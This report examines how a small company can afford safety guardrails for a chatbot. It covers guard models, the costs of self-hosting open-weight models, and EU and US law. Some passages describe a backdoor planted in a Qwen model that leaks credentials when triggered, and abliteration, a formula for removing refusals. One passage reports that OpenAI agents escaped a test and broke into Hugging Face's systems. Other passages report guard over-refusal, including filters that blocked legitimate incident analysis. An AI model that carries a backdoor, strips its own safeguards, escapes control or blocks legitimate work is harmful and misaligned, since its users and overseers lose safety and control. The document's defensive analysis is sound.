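where e is an average of the likeliest next tokens' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A small added network then adjusts the result. Training starts with the full written reasoning and replaces one step at a time with internal steps, until only the verdict remains as text.

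The Davis group trained on eight A100s, using 127,000 examples that already included reasoning. The schedule amounts to ten passes through the data. Assuming 800 tokens per example, this would take about 34 hours on one H100, or about $100, plus some extra computation for the internal steps.

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) present LR-Guard, a successor to their earlier guard, ARBITER. ARBITER writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces these texts with 32 learned tokens, eight for each case and sixteen for the comparison, and processes them all in a single pass.

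The table shows how long each check takes on an H100 and how much the homework company would pay to check 36.5 million requests a year if it paid $2.95 an hour for only the time it used.

| Guard | Reasoning | Time per check | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written | 4.41 seconds | $132,000 |
| CoLaGuard 8B | Internal | 0.34 seconds | $10,200 |
| ARBITER 8B | Written | 9.82 seconds | $294,000 |
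| LR-Guard 8B | Internal | 0.51 seconds | $15,100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | None | 0.11 seconds | $3,300 |

CoLaGuard is 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner, and LR-Guard is 19.4 times faster than ARBITER. LR-Guard's speedup is larger because ARBITER is slow. LR-Guard takes longer than CoLaGuard, although the two research groups may have used different settings. LR-Guard also names the words that made a prompt unsafe. If a company needs only the verdict, LR-Guard's time falls to 0.07 seconds.

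These savings matter more to small companies than to large ones. When Islam and colleagues processed 50 prompts at once, ARBITER's time fell to 0.66 seconds per prompt and LR-Guard's to 0.06, so LR-Guard's speed advantage shrank to 10.9 times. A busy provider can fill a batch that size almost instantly, but the homework company gets a request every 0.86 seconds on average and would have to wait 43 seconds.

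Internal reasoning leaves nothing for a person to read, which is a problem when a teacher asks why the chatbot blocked a student. LR-Guard has a second set of LoRA weights that can reconstruct the written reasoning on request. This reconstruction imitates ARBITER's reasoning, though, so it may not describe how LR-Guard reached its decision. The researchers also replaced the guard's internal states with those from a prompt of the opposite kind. This generally made the guard less confident in the right answer, so the states influence its verdict.

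### Reusing the chatbot's own computation

Running a separate guard model as large as the chatbot doubles the computation. The probe in Anthropic's filter avoids this by reading the chatbot's activations. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with a small network that runs beside the chatbot and reads its activations at every layer. The researchers work at Apple, but the adapters are small enough for a university to train.

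The table shows their results for a 7B Qwen model. Each score is the probability that a guard ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Guard | Extra compute | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot itself | Small | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Separate guard, 25 million parameters | Under 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
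| Probe | Under 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Adapter | Under 1% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The adapter did at least as well as a guard the size of the chatbot, except with models from Mistral and Google, where the large guard was slightly better. For the homework company, the probe may be enough to catch harmful messages, while the adapter would be more useful for catching invented facts. With Mistral's model, the adapter raised the score for catching invented facts from 0.62 to 0.90. But it takes more engineering than a probe and is just as tied to one version of the chatbot.

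Asking the chatbot to judge its own answer did barely better than guessing here, so a small company should test that method before copying it from Anthropic, whose models are much more capable.

An adapter can also change which words the chatbot chooses. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score. Krishna and colleagues combined two sets of scores:

final score = λ × (chatbot's score) + (1 − λ) × (adapter's score)

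If a classifier judges the request safe, λ is 1 and the chatbot answers as usual. Otherwise λ falls and the adapter steers the answer towards a refusal. The group tested this on Zephyr 7B, a model with no safety training, and compared it with safety fine-tuning by LoRA. At full strength, both methods cut the model's score for harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 0.58 to 0.04. Fine-tuning lowered its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 51.2 to 46.0, and the adapter lowered it to 48.7. The adapter method thus avoided about half of the drop in general knowledge for less than 2% extra compute, but it gives no protection when the classifier misses a harmful request.

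*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, presents another such method, SafeInfer, which adjusts the model's output as it generates. Banerjee varied one of its settings, γ, and found that a value of about 0.5 minimised both successful attacks and over-refusal, so in that test, at least, reducing one didn't require accepting more of the other.

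### Tuning the prompt and filter around a closed model

A company that rents a closed model can still change the prompt and the filter. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, written for a master's course at the University of St. Thomas, Abdulkadir (2025) tried every combination of four safety instructions and three filter settings around a 7B Mistral model. Testing all 48 on 150 prompts each required 7,200 answers and took about 16 hours on an A100, which would cost $47. An automated search found settings that were about as good using 1,470 answers, including a full retest of the best five.

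Without safeguards, the classifier counted 98% of answers to jailbreak prompts as harmful, and the better combinations of safeguards only lowered this to around 90%. The measurement was probably part of the problem. The same classifier ran the filter and judged the results, so the score should have dropped close to zero after the filter replaced every answer it flagged with a refusal. The classifier was probably reacting to the jailbreak prompt and counting refusals as harmful too. Abdulkadir acknowledges the danger of using one model for both jobs. A company that copies the method should use a second model as the judge.

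### How much better the new guards are

CoLaGuard's average F1 over ten tests is 8.2 points higher than that of Llama Guard 3. It leads by 12.4 points on the five tests that use datasets that also supplied training examples for CoLaGuard, and by 4.0 on the other five. The 4.0-point lead is entirely due to a 26-point lead on SafeRLHF, a dataset from the team behind BeaverTails, which is in CoLaGuard's training data. On the remaining four tests, Llama Guard 3 is ahead by 1.5 points on average.

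Llama Guard is also an easy baseline to beat. WildGuard, a 2024 classifier that doesn't reason, averages 82.5 on the same ten tests, compared with 83.8 for CoLaGuard. When Sai and colleagues removed all six internal steps from CoLaGuard, it still scored 80.9. Most of CoLaGuard's lead over Llama Guard therefore seems to come from the training data, which any group can reuse.

The Arizona researchers tested performance on unfamiliar data more directly, by training separate guards on three datasets and testing each guard on all three. The table compares LR-Guard with Islam and Surdeanu's earlier 304-million-parameter guard.

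| Guard and training data | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard 8B, same dataset | 88.0 | 88.9 | 83.7 |
| LR-Guard 8B, another dataset | 79.4–82.3 | 73.8–82.9 | 69.3–70.4 |
| 304M guard, same dataset | 87.5 | 87.7 | 78.6 |
| 304M guard, another dataset | 78.0–81.6 | 67.5–79.0 | 61.7–70.0 |

On two of the three datasets, the small guard nearly matches one 26 times its size if the small guard was trained on that kind of data. Both are less accurate on other kinds of data, and the small one usually loses more accuracy. A company with labelled examples from its own traffic can probably use a very small guard, but a company that downloads a finished guard should expect lower scores than the published ones.

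Even scores for the same guard on the same test vary between papers. Sai's group gives Llama Guard 3 8B an F1 of 68.5 on WildGuard's test prompts, while the Arizona group gives it 76.8. The difference is as large as CoLaGuard's headline improvement. Comparisons by people who aren't presenting their own guard would help. Majumdar's group came closer to that with its tests on Bluesky posts, where Llama Guard did far worse than on the usual benchmarks.

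High precision on a benchmark can also hide over-refusal. SEALGuard's flags were 99% correct on a test where more than a third of the prompts were harmful, and its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the harmless ones. If one in a thousand of the homework company's 100,000 daily requests were harmful, SEALGuard would catch 97 of those 100 but also block about 620 harmless requests, so only 14% of its flags would be correct. It could wrongly flag an even higher share of questions such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which comes from XSTest. Running XSTest takes only a few minutes, and a company should do it before installing a guard.

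Determined users can get past any of these guards. Long conversations may be a more common problem for the homework company, because a student can move from rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* to asking for a boyfriend over twenty messages, none of which looks alarming alone. The guards described here were mostly trained on single prompts or prompt-answer pairs. Sai and colleagues list adaptive attackers, other languages and agents' long-running behaviour as future work, so even a guard from 2026 may come with no evidence of how well it handles other languages, the weakness SEALGuard set out to fix.

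### After the paper is published

Researchers tend to produce new guards instead of maintaining old ones. The Melbourne researchers published SEALGuard and AdaptiveGuard in the same year but built them on different models, so a company that wants a guard for Lao that also learns from new attacks would have to combine the two itself. The Arizona group went from its small explainable guard to ARBITER and then to LR-Guard. This is reasonable, since researchers get credit for new methods and their students graduate, but it leaves companies to maintain whichever guard they install.

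Both Melbourne papers come with code and data, so the company could take over the maintenance. Training AdaptiveGuard on 50 examples of a new attack would take about 30 seconds. Labelling them would take a person 100 minutes and cost $83 at $50 an hour. The company would then have to check that the guard still catches older attacks. Yang and colleagues trained one guard on ten attacks in turn but tested it on each attack immediately after training on it, so their results don't show whether it still caught the first attack after the tenth. At the earlier rate of $3,000 for reading 1,800 test answers, a careful check after each update could cost far more than the update, unless the company labels a test set once and reuses it.

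## Self-hosted open-weight models: the deployer supplies the safeguards

The homework company runs an open-weight model on rented hardware, so it has more to maintain than its guard. If it used a closed model through an API, the provider would filter some requests, watch for misuse and fix faults in the model. Many companies choose open weights to save money and must then do these jobs themselves.

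### Who is switching and what they save

Most of the evidence on savings comes from the companies themselves. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. The article also cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run live products on Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60% to 90% less than American alternatives.

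These are all large companies. Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models, says open models took 29% of its traffic in one month, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Промпти для ШІ можуть працювати проти вас*. The developers behind that traffic probably include more small ones, but many of them may be using open models that somebody else hosts. The savings also seem to cover only the price of using the models, not the staff time spent on safeguards.

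### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on managing the risks of open-weight models. They point out that closed models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often come as bare files, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The two companies sort the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. For the homework company, the categories might include problems like these:

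- *Cybersecurity:* a student pastes in text that makes the chatbot reveal a password from its hidden instructions.
- *Data protection:* the chatbot repeats one student's details to another.
- *Content:* it encourages a student to hurt herself.
- *Human and AI interaction:* it plays a fourteen-year-old's boyfriend.
- *Bias:* it gives worse feedback on essays in some dialects.

A guard model can help with the content and interaction problems, but it does little about the others.

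Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to find out where a model came from before testing what it does. The main tool for this is a cryptographic signature. The publisher computes a short string from the model's files, which changes if anyone alters them, and signs it with a private key. The company computes the string from its own copy and uses the publisher's public key to check that it matches the signed one. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, describes this as a basis for trust between the producers and users of models. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA say the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

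Testing can't replace this check. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a 7B Qwen model. When researchers ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials as soon as it saw its trigger. If a share q of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, then n test prompts find the backdoor with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

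If a trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, the company's 1,800 test prompts would have a 0.2% chance of setting it off.

A signature proves only that nobody changed the files after the publisher signed them. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, note that developers of open-weight models usually don't disclose their training data and that outsiders have no guarantee about how training went. A model with a backdoor introduced during training would still have a valid signature.

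The model files can also be dangerous. Developers have often distributed models in the Pickle format, which can run any code an attacker has put in the file as soon as somebody loads it. The company can avoid this by accepting only Safetensors, a Hugging Face format that stores weights and doesn't run code when loaded.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on its intended task. So if the homework company compresses its chatbot to fit a cheaper graphics card, it should repeat its safety tests even though it hasn't retrained the model.

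Once the model is running, the two companies recommend layering input and output filters, access restrictions, limits on requests per user, and human oversight. They prefer controls that a company can update quickly, because retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. Somebody also has to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities, new forms of misuse, and changes to the site the model came from.

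### What a ten-person company can put together

Much of the software is free. In August 2026 NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed tools from NVIDIA and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition NVIDIA had launched in July. NVIDIA's Garak checks a model for data leaks and jailbreaks before release, and Microsoft's PyRIT automates red teaming. Microsoft's Assert turns a written requirement into tests, which could save the homework company some work in testing its own rule. NeMo Guardrails helps enforce safety policies while the model runs, and Mistral's Shieldstral is an open-weight safety classifier. OpenShell restricts what an agent can see and do. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free Cisco toolkit for tracing which model another one descends from.

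The table compares what a closed provider would typically do with what the company has to do when it hosts the model itself.

| Safeguard | Closed provider's part | Free tools for self-hosting | The company's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, safe files | Runs its own copy | Safetensors, Cisco's toolkit | Check signatures, decide whether to accept an unsigned model |
| Safety testing | Tests each release | Garak, PyRIT, Assert, Inspect | Write tests for its own rule, read answers, repeat after each change |
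| Filtering | Supplies general filters | NeMo Guardrails, Shieldstral, gpt-oss-safeguard | Write the policy, set thresholds, handle complaints |
| Limits on agents | Secures the tools it hosts | OpenShell | Decide what the agent may reach |
| Misuse | Monitors and bans accounts | Ordinary logging software | Set request limits, read flagged conversations, suspend users |
| New threats | Updates the model and filters | Public security notices | Assign someone to follow them and act |

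A closed provider wouldn't do everything in the last column. The homework company would still have to write its own policy and tests, because the provider doesn't know the company's rule or which users are under 18. Self-hosting does save some testing. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that a company's own copy stays fixed until the company changes it, while a provider's update can force customers to test again.

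A team of ten can't inspect training data that the developer never released, and it is unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor. It also sees only its own users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts, and used the findings to improve its safeguards. A provider with millions of users can notice an attack on one customer and protect the rest, while the homework company might learn of the attack only when a student tries it.

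Sharing incident reports could make up for part of this. The alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of incidents and near misses confidentially, inform those affected and publish recommendations. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, asked for comments on the proposal in August.

The company could also rent an open-weight model from a cloud provider that supplies some of the safeguards. Microsoft says it scans the most prominent models in its Azure catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. But a model the company has fine-tuned itself is not prominent, so the company would have to ask Microsoft whether the scans cover it.

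### How much of the saving is left

For the homework company, safeguards can use up the saving. Suppose a closed model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A request with 800 tokens in and 200 out then costs 0.18 cents. An H100 rented around the clock at $2.95 an hour can run both the open-weight chatbot and a guard. Suppose the guard flags 0.05% of requests as general misuse, the same as the refusal rate of Anthropic's weapons filter, and a reviewer paid $50 an hour spends two minutes reading each one. Suppose also that an engineer who earns $10,000 a month spends a quarter of the year on updates, security and retesting. In the second column, everything is ten times larger except the engineer's time.

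| Cost per year | 100,000 requests a day | 1 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $65,700 | $657,000 |
| Open-weight model: GPUs | $25,842 | $258,420 |
| Open-weight model: reading flags | $30,417 | $304,167 |
| Open-weight model: engineer | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Saved by self-hosting | −$20,559 | $64,413 |

The smaller company saves 61% before the cost of safeguards, which is within the range that Straight Arrow News reports, but it loses money once that cost is included. This result depends heavily on the staff time, which is a guess. If the company read only a tenth of the flags, it would save about $6,800. A company that compares only the API bill with the GPU bill will think it is saving almost $40,000, but it will save that much only if nobody does the safeguard work.

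### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA founded the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies, according to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. By early August it had more than 120 members. NVIDIA says in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that members will build and share open tools, and find and fix vulnerabilities.

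Nearly everything that members offered at the launch concerned security. HPE contributed to a system that verifies the identity of AI agents, IBM and Red Hat offered digitally signed software patches, and Microsoft supplied agents that search code for bugs. Of the 18 other members whose work NVIDIA described in August, only three offered something that clearly deals with how a model behaves towards people: Microsoft with its testing tools, Mistral with Shieldstral, and the coding company Cognition with a test of models' alignment and security. The two concerns sometimes overlap, since a jailbreak is both a security problem and a way to get harmful answers. But a company whose chatbot only talks to students has little use for most tools that control what agents can access.

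On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, developed with Microsoft and other alliance members. It combines a list of risks in five categories with tests and with post-training meant to fix the weaknesses the tests find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The suite covers sycophancy and harmful behaviour as well as code security, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*.

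The most useful part for a small developer may be a leaderboard that uses the same list of risks. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests open and closed models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so before downloading anything, the homework company can look for a model that is safe without refusing too much. The scores apply only to the original model, so the company would still have to test its fine-tuned version.

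Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* noted at the launch that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, and they are still missing from NVIDIA's later, much longer list of members. The first three had supported an open letter in July against banning open weights. OpenAI does share some safety resources, since it gives away gpt-oss-safeguard and the free-tools group ROOST distributes OpenAI's teen-safety policies. But the alliance lacks the laboratories with the most experience of running filters on large amounts of live traffic.

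NVIDIA moved the alliance to the Linux Foundation in September, which should make it less dependent on one company. NVIDIA has a strong commercial interest in open models because companies that run their own models need processors. It is also buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

### What the attack on Hugging Face showed

Supporters of open weights often cite an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their filters misclassified its work as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. NVIDIA says Hugging Face used the model to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

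This is good evidence that a provider's filter can stop a legitimate user during an attack, and that having the weights lets a skilled organisation keep working. It is weaker evidence that open models are safer. GLM 5.2 was useful because it would work with an attacker's code, and it might have done the same for the attacker. Hugging Face also had the hardware and security engineers to use it, whereas a ten-person company under attack would probably need outside help.

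The supporters also argue more broadly that many people can study an open model, find its faults and share repairs. The July letter, in the copy Microsoft published, adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The universities could repair DeepSeek's distilled models only because they had the weights, which supports the first argument. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models.

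Critics start from the fact that nobody can recall weights after release. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", as Cybernews reports. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that users can bypass an open model's safeguards, which makes them effectively meaningless. One common method, abliteration, works on the single direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation, the method replaces h with

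h − (h · r) r

This removes the part of h that points towards refusal and leaves the rest unchanged. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Willing and unwilling developers

The two sides are partly arguing about different people. The homework company wants its chatbot to behave safely, so Cappos's objection hardly applies to it. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training unless the company weakens them, and the guard works because the company leaves it on. Free tools lower the cost of safety for a developer like this, but they don't provide staff.

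A deployer who wants a harmful chatbot can delete the guard with a line of code. Making guards cheaper or more accurate doesn't prevent this, and neither does anything else that runs on the deployer's own server. Restraint has to come from the law or from what the original developer does before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes gated access and staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually and watches how people use the model. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge or make safeguards harder to train away, but Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found such methods either easy to get around or harmful to the model's useful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for these models.

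Many small developers may mean no harm but give safety little thought. They might download a model, see that it explains fractions well and never consider adding a guard. Free tools don't help developers who don't look for them. If the popular software for running open models turned on a guard by default, these developers would get some protection even if they didn't know they needed it.

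## What the law asks of small developers and fine-tuners

The main AI safety laws in the EU and US states put most of their duties on companies that train large models from scratch. A ten-person company that fine-tunes one of those models is usually not covered, though a legal duty could reach small developers who would never look for a free guard model.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

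The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose AI model from the provider of a product built on it. For example, Meta is the provider of Llama, while a company that builds a homework chatbot on it is the provider of the chatbot. A model provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

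The Act doesn't specify how far a company can change somebody else's model before it becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the usual test is whether

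compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably an error.

If the homework company's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. The company's fine-tune took 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of that threshold. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead uses a third of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which it usually considers a model general-purpose. That threshold is still about 140,000 times the compute used for the fine-tune. For models with systemic risk, the Commission uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead.

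The table converts these limits into money, at 40% utilisation and the November price of $2.95 per GPU-hour.

| Limit for a modification | FLOP | H100 hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | $68,000 |
| A third of the 8B model's training | 2.4 × 10²³ | 167,000 | $492,000 |
| Original figure unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $6.8 million |

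Even the two main stages of the Tülu 3 recipe for an 8B model, which take 272 GPU-hours, use only about 1/85 of the lowest compute limit. The Commission accepts that few modifications qualify now but expects more to qualify as developers spend more compute on them. An outside developer who matched the 113,000 GPU-hours of extra reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 could exceed the lowest limit.

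A company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission.

A company can also become a model provider without training anything. Some developers may prohibit others from using their model in the EU. If a company obtains such a model outside the EU and sells a product built on it inside the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The homework company should therefore read the licence before it chooses a base model.

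Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Abliteration removes refusals with hardly any compute, and even a small fine-tune on harmless data can weaken them. The Commission justifies the compute limit by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the systemic risk. But the effects of these smaller modifications may be just as hard to foresee.

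A regulator could in principle pursue someone who cheaply strips the safeguards from a very capable model, because under the guidelines the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is a significant change in systemic risk. That seems unlikely at the moment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with passing the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

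### When the product is high-risk

A company not covered by the model rules still has to follow the rules for its product. The Act's strictest product rules apply to uses it lists as high-risk, which in education include deciding admissions and evaluating what students have learned. A chatbot that explains fractions is probably not high-risk, but one that marks essays for schools probably is.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use training data that meet quality criteria, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also have a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product) and assess whether the product complies before selling it. These duties apply regardless of the size of the fine-tune. The provider of a chatbot that isn't high-risk must still tell users that they are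 talking to an AI.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, eased these duties for smaller companies. It postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified documentation form, which the bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept. Their quality management need only be proportionate to their size, but must still protect people to the same standard.

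The Omnibus also aims to let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified approach to quality management that was previously open only to microenterprises. A microenterprise has fewer than ten employees, so the homework company, with ten, would not have qualified under the old rule.

Small companies already had some protection from large fines. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and a small company faces whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum is €60,000. The Omnibus extends the lower limit to companies that have recently outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

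A small company may find it harder to get help from its model's developer. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs. This applies to general-purpose models even when their developers release them free under an open-source licence, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking the rule. But a company that downloads a model from Hugging Face doesn't negotiate a contract with Alibaba or Meta, and it is hard to see how one with ten employees would get either to sign an agreement.

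### What compliance might cost

Most people who estimate the cost of complying have an interest in the answer. ACT is a trade association that lobbies for app developers. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that members consider the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, and credits the Omnibus with addressing several of their concerns.

The best-known estimates of compliance costs date from 2021, before legislators agreed on the final Act. The Commission, which wanted its proposal to pass, estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000.

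Nearly all of the gap between the think tank's estimate and the Commission's headline figure comes from the quality management system. The think tank counted the system's full cost, which the Commission left out of its headline figure. The study behind the Commission's proposal estimated that a company without such a system would pay up to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

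If the homework company started marking essays for schools, complying would cost it €9,000 to €14,500 by the lower estimates, less than its $20,000 fine-tune. The higher estimate of €330,000 could close the company. The Commission's figure is probably too low for a ten-person business, which is unlikely to have a quality management system already. But a system proportionate to ten people should cost much less than €330,000. The simplified quality management route could therefore save small companies far more than the simplified form.

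### American laws that exempt by size

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, defined as models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Takes effect |
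|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | January 2027 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Lawyers disagree about whether New York's law includes a condition that a model's compute must have cost over $100 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) includes the condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares Illinois's thresholds with those of New York's law as legislators rewrote it in 2026, and mentions no such difference. The condition may be left over from the earlier version, and it makes no difference to a small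 developer.

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its law is the first in the United States to require this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

At the November price, reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $205 million. The EU's duties for model providers usually start at 10²³ operations, or about $205,000, which a well-funded start-up could spend on a single training run. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at the EU threshold. Only a handful have passed the American threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

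Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the 10²⁶ compute total includes fine-tuning and other later changes as well as the first training run. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or plans to use, so a small company that fine-tunes a model already over the limit doesn't have to count the original developer's compute.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a model covered by the bill would have become responsible for the result. Otherwise, responsibility would have stayed with the original developer. The compute threshold was 900 times the EU's lowest one, and reaching it would cost about $61 million at the November price.

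Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes as also limited to large frontier developers.

### Fewer checks, and who benefits

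Newsom's objection applies to the homework company. None of these laws would require the company to check whether fine-tuning had weakened its chatbot's refusals, unless the product counted as high-risk under EU law.

Lowering the American thresholds wouldn't fix this either, because those laws cover a different kind of harm. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives one teenager bad advice about self-harm falls under child-safety and consumer law instead.

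The case for exemptions is that compliance, like fine-tuning, is mostly a fixed cost. If an annual audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 50% at one earning $2 million. Strict rules for everyone could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, warns against letting the leading companies "form a safety cartel". He believes many of their safety concerns are sincere. But they also have expensive models to pay for and few defences against cheaper competitors, so they have a commercial reason to want rules that suit them. He objects to the companies writing the rules, not to strict rules as such, and points to the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk as a better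 approach.

The size thresholds are a good answer to the argument about fixed costs, because Illinois's audits apply to companies that can easily afford them, and a new competitor pays nothing for them until it is large. This answer may weaken as training runs keep growing, because the compute threshold is fixed. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A start-up that trained such a model would have to report critical safety incidents even if its revenue was far below $500 million.

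Restrictions on open-weight models could hurt small developers more than any of these duties. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that she is suspicious of the timing of American companies' calls for slower development, because Chinese open-weight models are undercutting those companies on price. She also thinks the companies' safety concerns are real.

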